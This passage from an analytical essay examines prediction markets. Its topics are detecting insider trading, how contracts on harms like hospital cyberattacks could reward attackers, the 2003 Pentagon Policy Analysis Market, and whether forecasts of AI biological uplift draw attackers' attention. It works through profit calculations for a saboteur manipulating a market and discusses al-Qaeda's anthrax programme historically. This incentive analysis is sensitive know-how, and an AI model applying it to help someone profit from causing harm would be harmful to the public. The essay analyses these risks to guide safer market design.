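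The score also depends on which moment counts as the news. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. It opened at $0.25 and stood at $0.335 just before an American operation there on 3 April, for a score of 0.085/0.75, or 11%. Traders then decided that the operation would not count, and the price fell below one cent before the contract paid Yes on 9 April. Measuring up to an hour before settlement instead gives a score of −33%. Neither figure is good evidence about insiders, because the largest price movements came from a dispute over the contract's wording.

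Nechepurenko suggests that a person should review any contract that scores above 25% and moved noticeably in the half hour or two hours before the news. The Iran contract would not qualify. He drew the threshold from this one case and says it is not robust.

He then tried the score on 12,708 markets in which insiders seemed plausible. He could calculate it for 88 of them, and the result held up in only 12 when he moved the cutoff earlier by up to a day. Of the 32 markets in the inventory of documented cases, only one yielded a score, a contract on American approval of a Bitcoin fund. Its score was about 1%, and it wasn't one of the 12 markets, so the score has not yet picked out a known insider case. The most common obstacle, according to Nechepurenko, was ambiguous wording, because a word like "strike" or "custody" may not refer to any single moment. The score might suit the example contract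 better, since a company's announcement has a clear time, though an opening price of $0.10 is at the edge of the range the method accepts.

Price impact, or how far trades move the price, is another way to look for informed trading without examining accounts. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) adapted Kyle's λ and a related measure to 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. It found that informed trading moved prices more in single-name markets, which concern one company or person, as the example contract does, than in broad ones. But the gap between bid and ask was only modestly wider in single-name markets, because customers there overpay for Yes and market makers can use that surplus to cover their losses to insiders. A market with a narrow gap may therefore still have insiders.

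### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good test produces mostly false positives when insiders are rare. Suppose one pairing in 1,000 is an insider's, and a test flags 80% of insider pairings and 1% of the others. Among a million pairings, it would correctly flag 800 of the 1,000 insider pairings and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 others. Only about 7% of the 10,790 flags would be correct.

The same test works much better where insiders are more common. About 11% of Polymarket's busier markets concern military, regulatory or corporate events, by Nechepurenko's count. If all the insiders trade in those markets and positions are spread evenly across all markets, the share of insiders there rises to almost 0.9%. The last row of the table uses the earlier rough estimate that 37% of military long shots are informed.

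| Where the test looks | Insiders' share of positions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| All markets | 0.1% | 7% |
| Military, regulatory and corporate markets | 0.9% | 42% |
| Long shots on military action | 37% | 98% |

Even if insiders placed only 5% of those long-shot bets, about 81% of the flags would be correct. This is a good reason to concentrate on the $8 billion of trading in markets that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective classifies as high-risk, although doing so would miss insiders in other markets.

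A second test with the same error rates would raise the 7% to about 86% if its errors were independent of the first test's. But most tests use the size, timing and success of a bet, so one large lucky bet can trigger several of them. Nechepurenko sketches a system that scores accounts separately for each type of market, applies the leakage score to markets where suspicious accounts hold large positions, and sends the remaining cases to human reviewers. He has not tested the system, and the leakage score currently works on very few markets.

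### The trader who bet on two Senate races

A dispute after the 2026 midterm elections shows how these signals can mislead. On 6 November the New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged large, profitable bets on the Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan. Someone had placed them on Polymarket and Kalshi before the release of polls that favoured the candidates the trader had backed. The story raised the question of whether the trader had seen the polls early.

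Two days later, Abrams (2026) replied in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, published on the cryptocurrency news site The Block. He traced linked accounts and found a wealthy cryptocurrency investor with a long history of big, risky trades. A screen that compares a trader's bets only within a single account can therefore flag a bet as extraordinary when it is routine for the account's owner.

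Abrams also matched blockchain transfers to trades on Kalshi. He concluded that the trader may have bet $153,000 on the Nebraska race about ten minutes after the poll appeared. If so, those bets were a quick response to public news. The match is an inference, since Kalshi does not publish its customers' names.

The Times itself had reported two facts in the trader's favour. The trader bet on Michigan while the Times and its polling partner, Siena, were still interviewing voters, and held the bets until election day. Someone with an early copy of a poll could have sold as soon as its publication raised the price. But a person who had seen a favourable poll might also have held on for the larger payout, so holding the bets is limited evidence of innocence. Two experts who reviewed Abrams's findings told him that the evidence did not strongly suggest foul play.

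The accusation looks doubtful on the published evidence, but it has not been disproved. The researchers used public records to raise the suspicion, and a journalist used the same records to challenge it within two days. If all the trades had been on Kalshi, only the exchange and its regulator could have checked the accusation.

### What an exchange can check

An exchange that verifies identities knows its customers' names and can find out where they work, whereas outside researchers see only account numbers. Suppose the developer employs 60% of the insiders in the base-rate example, but only one in 1,000 of the innocent customers the test flags. If a flagged customer works for the developer, the chance that she is an insider rises from 7% to 98%. If she doesn't, it falls only to about 3%, because the other 40% of insiders are contractors, officials, relatives and friends.

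The exchange can then question the customer, suspend her account or refer the case to the CFTC or to prosecutors. The CFTC and prosecutors can demand the employer's records, which may show whether she had opened the test results. Mitts and Ofir mention two early enforcement cases, in which a political candidate and a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast received modest fines. The exchanges' own caseload is much larger. KEDM's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026), a public radio report from late October, indicates the scale, though a count of investigations does not show how many traders had done anything wrong.

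Exchanges have different duties to watch for misconduct. Kalshi must do so because it is federally registered, while Polymarket's main exchange is offshore. Mitts, quoted by Columbia Law School, says the platforms allow completely anonymous trading and that Van Dyke, whom investigators traced easily, is the exception. Mitts wants regulators to make a platform liable if it doesn't investigate a customer who it knows keeps exploiting inside information.

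He argues that this would also benefit the platforms, because ordinary customers will leave one that is known for insider trading. He may be too optimistic, given that Polymarket's chief executive was still praising such disclosures in 2025.

### Catching a leak too late

Late detection still helps against ordinary fraud, because an exchange can take back the profit and a court can compensate the people who lost money. But if the example contract jumps to $0.46 and a rival government decides to start a weapons programme in response, neither remedy will reverse that decision.

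Most of the methods above work only in retrospect. Mitts and Ofir's score and both of Gómez-Cram and colleagues' methods use profit, which is unknown until the contract pays out, and the leakage score requires a public event. Even a system that flagged a purchase within a second could not stop it from affecting the price, because in Glosten and Milgrom's model the price adjusts immediately after each trade.

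Catching one insider may still deter the next. The engineer in the earlier example could make about $23,000 from her trade. If getting caught would cost her $300,000 in pay and penalties, a 20% chance of being caught means an expected cost of $60,000, which gives her good reason not to trade. At a 5% chance, the expected cost is only $15,000, less than she could make. Deterrence therefore depends on reliable detection, and on employees who believe in it and think about the risk.

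Public alerts can also spread the secret, because they show everyone which way the insider is betting. *ForesightFlow* proposes an alert service on the messaging app Telegram and a public data feed, although Nechepurenko had not yet trained the detector behind them when he described it in May. Supporters of such a service could argue that ordinary traders deserve a warning before they sell to an insider.

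Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer's model has crossed the threshold, and a 50% chance that an employee buys heavily if it has. The detector catches 80% of such purchases and raises a false alarm on 5% of contracts. The chance of an alert is then 43% if the model has crossed and 5% if it hasn't, so a reader who sees an alert should raise her estimate from 10% to about 49%. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to 1%, the same alert should raise her estimate to about 82%. Reducing false alarms protects innocent traders from suspicion, but it also makes each alert more useful to a rival.

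Part of that rise may already be in the price, and bots that copy suspected insiders can spread the signal without any official alert. Still, a confidential alert to the exchange and the developer would be just as useful for punishing the insider and would reveal much less to rivals. Suspending trading is harder to hide, since customers will wonder why it happened. After the developer's announcement, publishing the evidence reveals much less, and journalists can check it as Abrams did.

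### A market with forty traders

A contract on a biological threshold would probably attract few traders, and the statistical methods need many. Almost all of Mitts and Ofir's signals would be weak there. In a market with only fifteen bets, an unusually large one is little evidence of inside knowledge, and a new account has no earlier bets for comparison. Profit is unknown until the contract pays. The time between a bet and the announcement can't be measured in advance either, because nobody outside the company knows when the announcement will come. One-sided betting is also weak evidence, because most people who buy a small yes/no contract buy only one side.

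The skill test would work no better, because if developers announced two biological crossings a year, a trader who bet on nothing else would need five years to reach ten events. Nechepurenko's leakage score depends on how quickly events of each kind usually happen, and his first estimate for corporate announcements came from just five markets. *ForesightFlow* also leaves out markets with less than about $50,000 in trading, for which the public index it uses usually holds no trade history. A contract as thinly traded as Kalshi's on a safety pause would be excluded.

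There are also very few confirmed cases for training or checking a detector. Nechepurenko estimates that Polymarket had 10 to 30 high-confidence cases of informed trading over two years, across military, corporate and regulatory markets. A detector trained on officers who bet on air strikes may miss bets by a laboratory technician, who could know a result weeks before anyone sets the announcement date.

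However, a small market is easy to inspect by hand. If forty verified customers hold positions, the exchange can compare all forty names with the developer's staff list. Even if 1% of innocent customers matched by mistake, perhaps through a shared name, the exchange should expect less than one false lead. The comparison works best with a standing list of all staff and contractors, which the developer updates on a fixed schedule. If the developer instead sends a special list of people who have seen a new biological result, it reveals to the exchange that there is a result to protect.

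None of this covers Metaculus or Manifold, which have most of the questions that resemble the example contract. Their users do not trade for real money, so there are no profits to trace and less reason to verify anyone's identity. When only three people have forecast when Anthropic will report reaching its next CBRN level, an employee who enters the date she has heard at work can shift the published estimate while looking like any other volunteer.

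## Whether a market can pay people to cause the harm it predicts

Some traders can change the outcome they bet on, unlike most of the suspected insiders in the last section. Suppose a contract trades at $0.02 and pays $1 if somebody uses an AI model in an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers by the end of the year. A friend of the attackers might hear of the plan and buy the contract. An engineer at the AI developer might notice the attackers misusing the model, keep quiet about it and buy. Or somebody with the right skills, who would otherwise have left hospitals alone, might buy and then carry out the attack.

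The friend's purchase doesn't make the attack more likely, and might even give the hospital a warning. Only the engineer and the new attacker create a moral hazard, because the contract may change what they do. Insider trading law fits them badly because, as Macey and Enriques point out, someone who trades on her own plans has stolen no information. They describe a mild example from July 2026, when the CFTC penalised the former congressman George Santos for trading a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The CFTC found that he had also tried to move the price by posting misleading statements about his plans. He had to give up about $17,600 and pay a fine of $17,500.

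### What an attacker could earn

Someone with no other reason to attack will do so only if her expected trading profit exceeds the cost of acting plus the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the amount of money that would make her willing to accept the punishment. Most people would refuse on moral grounds, whatever profit they were likely to make. Some people would attack even without a market, so a market doesn't change their decision, though it may help to pay for the attack.

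Under the logarithmic rule described earlier, a trader who is certain that the attack will happen can earn up to b ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9b, by pushing the price from 2% to nearly 100%. That is about $39,000 when b = $10,000 and $3.9 million when b = $1 million. Suppose the attack costs $5,000 to carry out, the attacker has a 20% chance of getting caught, and she would want $2 million to accept the prison sentence. She would then need to expect to earn more than $405,000 from the trade, which is possible only if b is above about $104,000.

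Few attackers can be certain of success. A trader who puts the chance at s does best by moving the price from p to s, and her expected profit is then b[s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))]. The table applies this formula to several people who start from a price of 2%.

| Trader | Expected profit, b = $10,000 | Expected profit, b = $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who is certain to succeed | $39,000 | $3.9 million |
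| Attacker with an even chance of success | $12,700 | $1.27 million |
| Engineer whose silence raises the chance of an attack to 10% | $840 | $84,000 |
| Defender who makes the attack impossible | $200 | $20,000 |

The engineer's profit is small, but so is her risk. She doesn't break into anything, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she saw the warning signs and ignored them. If she has a 5% chance of losing $300,000 in pay and penalties, her expected loss is $15,000. An $840 profit would not tempt her, but $84,000 might. A market deep enough to allow the larger profit could therefore corrupt people who would never consider an attack.

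A market can also pay people to prevent harm. A defender can bet on No, fix the hospital's computers and collect. But when the price is already 2%, she earns only 2 cents on a contract that pays $1, while an attacker who is certain to succeed earns 98 cents by betting on Yes. The two rewards are equal only at a price of 50%, and contracts on disasters seldom trade that high.

### A million dollars a question

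Existing contracts on AI safety, such as Kalshi's on a safety pause, are far too small to tempt a rational attacker. The essay *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* describes a much larger hypothetical case, with 100 Polymarket questions about AI and $1 million of liquidity for each.

How much a saboteur could win depends on what "liquidity" means. If it means that b is $1 million, she could win the $3.9 million above. If it means that the sponsor will lose at most $1 million on a Yes, b is about $256,000 and she could take at most $1 million from the subsidy. On Polymarket's order book, she would win money from the sponsor and any other traders who sold to her. Even $1 million is more than twice what the attacker in the example needs. A single event could also settle several of the 100 questions, as one night's bombing did for the contracts on Iran in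 June 2025.

The essay does not propose a contract on hospital attacks, and it says that more carefully targeted spending would do more good. Most questions about AI progress would give nobody a reason to hurt anyone. The danger comes from questions about harm, which are also the ones a public-health agency or relief fund would most like answered.

The essay's other idea, a fund that pays out early when a forecast of a huge cyberattack reaches 5%, could reward people for moving the forecast without causing an attack. With b at $10,000, pushing the price from 2% to 5% under the logarithmic rule loses about $310 if no attack comes. A consultancy that expected a contract from a $100 million fund could easily afford that loss. With b at $1 million, the same push would lose about $31,000. Adding liquidity makes a false alarm more expensive, but it raises the reward for a real attack in the same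 proportion.

### Assassination markets and the Pentagon

The fear that a market might pay for a crime is older than the large prediction platforms. In the mid-1990s the American engineer Jim Bell circulated an essay called "Assassination Politics", which proposed that people anonymously contribute digital cash to a prize for whoever correctly predicted the date of a named official's death. The killer is best placed to make that prediction, so the prize works as a bounty.

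Contributors to Bell's scheme would want the official dead, while the sponsor of a forecasting market wants information, but a killer could profit from either because both pay for a correct prediction. *What are prediction markets?*, an introductory essay, calls this the assassination market objection and connects it with the Policy Analysis Market, a project the Pentagon cancelled in 2003.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding research on prediction markets in 2001. Hanson, one of the designers, writes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that they planned to forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in eight Middle Eastern countries. They also wanted traders to estimate how one event would affect another, such as how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect the country's stability. The project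 had $50,000 to subsidise the market, which limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. Trading was due to start on 1 September 2003 with 100 testers, who would each receive $100 to trade with.

On 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project at a press conference. The Defense Department scrapped it less than 24 hours later, CNN Money (2003) reported. Wyden described a trader who buys contracts on a prime minister's assassination at 5 cents each and makes 95 cents on each when the prime minister is killed. Tom Daschle, who led the Senate Democrats, said the programme could encourage people to commit terrorism.

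Hanson maintains that the senators were wrong to say people would be able to bet on individual attacks. The main contracts were on national and regional totals, but one of these totals was Western casualties from terrorism, which a single large attack could have raised. The project's publicity made this an easy mistake. A sample screen on its website included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack, and DARPA had described the wider programme to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel. By 2005 Hanson was arguing markets might also help to predict specific features of terrorist attacks. The investor Peter (2005), in *Terrorism Futures*, called this a defence of the straw man that the project's critics had attacked.

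Macey and Enriques would ban the contract on a biological attack but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran. That distinction is hard to keep, because a bet that a ruler will leave office may also pay if somebody kills him. In 2026 both Kalshi and Polymarket listed contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would stop being Iran's supreme leader. When he died, Polymarket paid the full dollar, while Kalshi paid the last price before his death, to avoid rewarding people for killing.

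Kalshi's approach reduces the reward but doesn't remove it. The economist Rajiv Sethi points out in *Trading on Violence* that someone who knows of an attack, or can carry it out, may push the price up beforehand. Under the logarithmic rule with b = $10,000, an attacker who moved the price from 2% to 99% would earn about $38,200 if the contract paid the last price and $39,000 if it paid the full dollar.

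### Hanson's replies

Hanson defends these markets by arguing that the stakes are small, that investigators can trace the trades, and that attackers who trade reveal their plans. He makes the first two arguments in his chapter of *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006). In general, he asks whether a market is worse than the institutions it would replace, such as committees of experts, which people can also lie to and manipulate.

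He was right about the stakes in 2003, when a tester with $100 could not have financed much terrorism. Most contracts on AI danger are about as harmless today, but his reply does not apply to the busiest offshore markets. The six Polymarket accounts that bet on the February strike on Iran made about three times what the attacker in the example needs.

*Roll the bones* (2003), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, objected that even small bets could pay well. There are hundreds of thousands of possible targets, each with a tiny chance of attack, so an efficient market would offer very long odds on any one of them. At a price of a tenth of a cent per dollar of payout, a $40 bet would pay $40,000. But the total profit still depends on the market's depth, because somebody has to take the other side of the bet. Under the logarithmic rule, a starting price of 0.1% allows a maximum profit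 only about 77% higher than a starting price of 2%, so long odds mainly reduce the money the attacker needs to start with.

Traceable trades raise the attacker's expected penalty. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, an essay on Hanson's blog, recommends first making sure that investigators can subpoena trading records when they suspect a crime. Sethi reports that Kalshi, which verifies its customers' identities, has conducted more than 200 investigations into insider trading. He writes that Polymarket's offshore exchange does not know who its traders are. Prosecutors still charged Van Dyke, so pseudonyms don't guarantee safety, but they may lower the attacker's risk of getting caught. If that risk fell from 20% to 10%, the profit she needed would fall from $405,000 to $205,000.

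Hanson's chapter also recommends anonymous trading, so that managers cannot punish employees who contradict their optimistic forecasts. A company can hide traders' names from managers and still keep them for investigators, but an exchange that never collects names cannot identify traders to investigators.

Wyden had asked why terrorists wouldn't go online and bet. Hanson told Bailey in *Betting On Terror* (2003) that if they did, they would be giving up information for money, and "we're bribing them to tell us what they are going to do". This argument works well for the attackers' friend. The chance to profit might persuade her to betray a plot that she would never report to the police, and the attackers would have one more reason to distrust each other.

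It works less well when the attacker herself is trading, because she decides how much to buy and when. Under the logarithmic rule with b = $10,000, she could earn about $16,000 by raising the price from 2% to 10%, while risking only about $850. A hospital might not know whether a price of 10% reflected an attack, a rumour or one excited gambler. She could also wait until the last hour or so, as the Magamyman account did before the strike on Iran. The hypothetical contract doesn't name the hospital either. A contract on one particular hospital would give a better warning, but it would also identify the building she had to attack to collect the money.

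Wyden also worried that terrorists might use trades to mislead intelligence agencies. Bailey imagined contracts on 50 Middle Eastern leaders, one of whom is killed in an average year, so that each contract starts at 2%. Terrorists who pushed one leader's price to 4% would distract only slightly from the other 49, and better-informed traders would take their money. Hanson adds in his chapter that traders who expect manipulation have more reason to do research, which can make prices more accurate on average. But he concedes that terrorists might time their largest attacks for when the price is most wrong. The market could then get better at predicting attacks in general while missing more of the worst ones.

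### Rewarding forecasters when nothing happens

An organiser can remove the incentive for harm by changing how it pays forecasters, but this is expensive. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives participants no reason to take actions that hurt the principal, the person or organisation that wants the forecast. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) notes that some influence on the outcome is welcome, such as when someone bets that software will be ready on time and then works harder to finish it.

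To avoid paying forecasters to cause a harmful event, a tournament on that event alone must pay each forecaster at least as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, whatever she predicted. Suppose an organiser pays each forecaster $100 minus $100 times her Brier score. Someone who forecasts a 90% chance of a hospital attack gets $99 if it happens and $19 if it doesn't, so she earns $80 more if the attack happens. If the organiser also promises every forecaster $100 if no attack takes place, she gets $99 after an attack and $119 without one. The extra payment doesn't depend on her forecast, so she still does best by stating her true estimate.

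The organiser has to make that promise to everyone who might cause the attack. With 1,000 forecasters, the extra payments come to $100,000 in a year without an attack, the most likely outcome. In an ordinary market with an automated market maker, all the traders share one subsidy, however many there are. Shi and colleagues proved that this difference is unavoidable in general. In the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with n participants costs the principal on the order of n times as much as one that is not principal-aligned. They found a similar result when the principal's interests are uncertain or when participants can take only certain actions.

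A company could meet these conditions in a small tournament for its own staff, but an offshore exchange could not, because one person with 50 accounts could collect 50 payments for a year without an attack. Bets on other platforms can also outweigh the organiser's payment. A forecaster who holds 5,000 Yes contracts elsewhere gains $5,000 from an attack, so a $100 payment from the organiser won't remove her incentive to cause one.

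Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, apply the same idea to workers who can delay a project. They describe a scoring system under which a worker could slow down to make a manager's prediction of a late finish come true. Their remedy is a score that rewards accurate forecasts but never rises when the work takes longer. This remedy assumes that the worker gains nothing from delay outside the scoring system, which would be false for an engineer with a secret bet on a missed deadline.

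### Two executives who both trade

Traders who control an outcome can also make a price accurate but useless. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) study two people who trade one after the other and then vote. The contract pays the average of their votes. The two traders could be executives who decide whether their company will declare that a model has crossed its biological threshold. The price starts at 50%, and each executive has her own view of the test results.

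Under the logarithmic rule, the first executive raises the price to 80%. The second then does best by raising it to 100%, and both vote Yes. With b = $10,000, they earn about $4,700 and $2,200 without making an agreement. The first stops at 80% because above that price the second would earn more by moving it back to 50% and voting No.

The final price correctly predicts the vote, but it shows almost nothing about the tests. Chakraborty and Das find that this happens when the second person is likely enough to trade. When she probably won't trade and will vote honestly, the first person has to estimate her vote, which makes the price informative. A developer's announcement usually involves more than two people, and most executives would not risk their careers for a few thousand dollars. Still, a precautionary announcement is easy to make when the evidence is unclear, and a bet could tip the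 decision.

### Bombs, pacemakers and put options

Stock markets have long offered saboteurs much larger rewards, and few people seem to have taken them. *Market Sabotage is Rare* argues that prediction markets, which usually have less money at stake, should therefore see even less sabotage. Most of its examples are failed attempts. In 2002 Roger Duronio, an employee of the financial firm PaineWebber, spent $20,000 on put options, which gain value when a share price falls, and then set off destructive code in about a thousand of the firm's computers. According to Hanson's chapter, the attack did $3 million in damage, but the share price did not fall and the authorities soon caught him. In 2010 somebody who had bet against a European company's shares poisoned its chief executive, who survived.

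In the most violent case, a man set off three bombs beside the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund in April 2017. He had bought put options on the club's shares. The bombs injured a player and a police officer, but the share price did not collapse. His unusual trades helped the police find him, and a court later sentenced him to 14 years in prison for attempted murder.

These cases support Hanson's claim that the crime is hard to carry out profitably. A saboteur needs money, skill and access, and any partner she recruits to supply what she lacks may report her. But Duronio and the Dortmund bomber both carried out their attacks, and investors barely reacted. A contract on whether such an attack would take place would have paid them regardless of how stock prices moved. Comparing the amounts of money in the two kinds of market therefore makes prediction markets look safer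 than they are.

Life insurance and sports betting are closer comparisons, because both pay directly on an event that one person can cause. Hanson acknowledges that people have committed murder for life insurance. In 1774 Britain's Parliament tried to limit that motive by voiding policies that benefited people with no genuine interest in the insured person's life. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged two baseball pitchers with rigging pitches so that gamblers could win bets on them. A commenter on *Market Sabotage is Rare* said he would rather see a history of horse poisonings than one of chief executive poisonings. A fair estimate of the risk to prediction markets would have to include both histories.

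The security company MedSec believed it had found flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices that hackers could exploit. Instead of first reporting them to the manufacturer, it took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets against companies. In 2016 Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares, published the claims and shared its profits with MedSec. The trade involved no attack, but the share price fell by about 5% on the day of publication. US regulators later confirmed that some of the devices were vulnerable. The investors could say that they had exposed a real danger, but patients learned of it before the manufacturer had a repair ready, and so did anyone who might want to harm them.

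Hackers have also made money from shares without damaging anything. Security Boulevard's *Hacking for Fun, Profit—and Now, Wagers* (2026) describes a conspiracy that prosecutors valued at $90 million, in which hackers stole company earnings reports and traded on them before publication. Like the attackers' friend, they knew the results but did not change them. The article points out that a prediction market could pay a hacker either for causing an outcome or for knowing it in advance.

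Evidence that terrorists profit from trading shares is weak. The official investigation of the attacks of 11 September 2001 found no suspicious trades. In late 2023 the law professors Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts (who later screened Polymarket) reported unusual short selling of Israeli shares before the Hamas attack of 7 October. The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange disputed the study, and Jackson and Mitts had to correct a profit estimate that was a hundred times too high because they had confused shekels with agorot, which are hundredths of a shekel. Even if someone traded on the plan, Hamas had its own reasons for attacking. The trading would show at most that people who know of an attack can profit from it, and would be little evidence that a market can cause one.

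### What one person could do with AI

The outcomes most worth forecasting would mostly be expensive for any bettor to bring about. A developer needs hundreds of staff and a lot of computing power to build a model that crosses a biological capability threshold. Smaller events are much easier to arrange.

| Event | Who could bring it about | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A minor incident involving an AI agent | Almost any user, by carelessness or by staging it | The contract's definition of an incident |
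| A published demonstration that a model's safeguards fail | A skilled outsider | Finding a failure |
| An announcement that a model has crossed a threshold | A few executives | Colleagues, regulators and the company's reputation |
| The theft of a model's weights | A few insiders, or a capable group of hackers | Security and severe penalties |
| A cyberattack by AI that does $1 billion of damage | Probably a well-organised group | Skill, luck and severe penalties |
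| A model that gives serious help with biological weapons | A large developer | Staff, time and computing power |

AI could move events up the table. If models let one person do work that used to require a team, acting costs less and there is less risk that a partner will talk. Better models may also help defenders trace the attacker, so the effect on the expected penalty is harder to predict.

The incentive to spread an infectious disease can depend on the details of the contract. *How much danger should we accept from prediction markets?*, a forum post, considers a Kalshi contract on US measles cases for which the maximum position appeared to be $25,000. The writer estimated that an infected person could make about $15,000 by passing the disease to 200 people. Nobody is known to have tried, and deliberately infecting that many people would be difficult. But a small change near the end can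 decide a contract on an exact number of cases, unlike a contract on a national epidemic.

Contracts on published demonstrations of misuse probably pose the most immediate problem. Producing a demonstration may be legal, it costs little, and the researcher may think she is doing the public a favour. She faces almost no expected penalty, so she doesn't need $405,000 to make it worthwhile. Even a market with b = $1,000 could pay her about $3,900 if the price started at 2%. But the contract pays only if she publishes. If she reports the failure privately and the developer fixes it before anyone else hears of it, the public is safer but her contracts expire worthless.

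## Whether forecasts point attackers towards new methods

A forecast could also influence an attacker who never trades on it. A widely reported forecast of an AI-assisted epidemic, for example, might make her reconsider a method that she had dismissed as impossible. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, and it makes publishing a forecast harmful on balance only if five things are true:

- Attackers see the forecast, or news coverage of it.
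- The forecast changes what they believe about a method.
- The new belief changes what they attempt.
- The new attempt is more dangerous than what they would otherwise have done.
- The added harm exceeds the harm that defenders prevent by using the same forecast.

### A message on a computer in Kabul

The best-known evidence comes from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda. In November 2001 a looter took a desktop computer from one of the group's buildings in Kabul after an American bombing raid. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the Wall Street Journal bought it from him for $1,100, and US officials confirmed that the files were genuine. The Journal's own story, *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001), describes hundreds of documents dating back to early 1997.

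On 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book on chemical and biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, quotes the message at length. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning that they were easy to make.

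So at least one very dangerous attacker was paying attention to experts' warnings. He had read most of a specialist book and was following up its references. Forecasts of AI capabilities usually get far less publicity than the warnings he had heard, and few people will see a Metaculus question with three forecasters. But the general press reports the larger studies, so an attacker could come across their numbers without visiting a forecasting site.

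It is less certain that the warnings changed what al-Qaeda believed. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that "the enemy" may have been the US defence secretary, William Cohen, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda's leadership had included a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. Al-Zawahiri's "only" is therefore hard to take literally. He was urging a colleague to recruit a specialist, which gave him a reason to present the weapons as a neglected opportunity.

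Peter Klein, a producer for the American television programme 60 Minutes, told WNYC Studios' *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) that "the enemy" in al-Zawahiri's message meant him and every other reporter who covered bioterrorism. Klein's best-known report, on smallpox, aired in October 2000, eighteen months after al-Zawahiri wrote the message, so it could not have given al-Zawahiri the idea. Klein said that his future reports would be the same on air, but that he would no longer consider filming a scientist who offered to demonstrate a method. A forecaster can similarly publish a probability without explaining how the attack might work.

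The warnings that impressed al-Zawahiri were also partly wrong. They led him to believe that biological weapons were simple to make, and his own programme soon showed that they were not. In this respect, the warnings were closer to a false alarm than to an information hazard. A well-calibrated forecast that gave a small group almost no chance of success might have put him off.

### Methods at which attackers fail

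Al-Zawahiri acted on his new belief by starting a weapons programme with Atif the following month, although they gave it only $2,000 to $4,000. They used a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The next man in charge had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon his laboratory when US-led forces invaded Afghanistan in October 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and equipment, but when its members tried to spread anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, they used a harmless strain.

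Warnings might even save lives if they draw attackers towards methods at which they fail. Al-Qaeda's plan to hijack airliners killed almost 3,000 people while its biological programme was producing nothing. But the invasion of Afghanistan interrupted that programme before anyone could see how far it would get, so its lack of results is only limited reassurance. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, an official US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first thought.

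A method that nearly always fails can still be the more dangerous choice. Suppose a group's bomb plots kill 10 people on average, and a successful biological attack would kill 100,000. Switching to biology makes the group more dangerous if its chance of success is above one in 10,000. If the chance is one in 100,000, switching saves nine lives on average. The danger of attracting attackers to biology therefore depends on how much AI improves their chances of success.

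In a randomised trial in 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had several AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. Those percentages represent about four people with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

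Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed, about five times the actual figure. Virologists, the group best qualified to warn the public, overestimated the most, with a median of 40%. They were therefore the most likely to make the work sound easy, much as the experts of the 1990s had done.

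The trial used AI models from the summer of 2025, so it is out of date as a guide to what AI can do now. It also tested novices, whereas al-Zawahiri had concluded that hiring a specialist was the fastest and cheapest approach. After learning the results, the forecasters still expected novices to do better over time. They predicted that 7% would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

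### What an attacker could learn from the biology forecasts

The most prominent forecast in this field is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The institute asked the panel to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change under thirteen scenarios for AI capabilities and under various safeguards.

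| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
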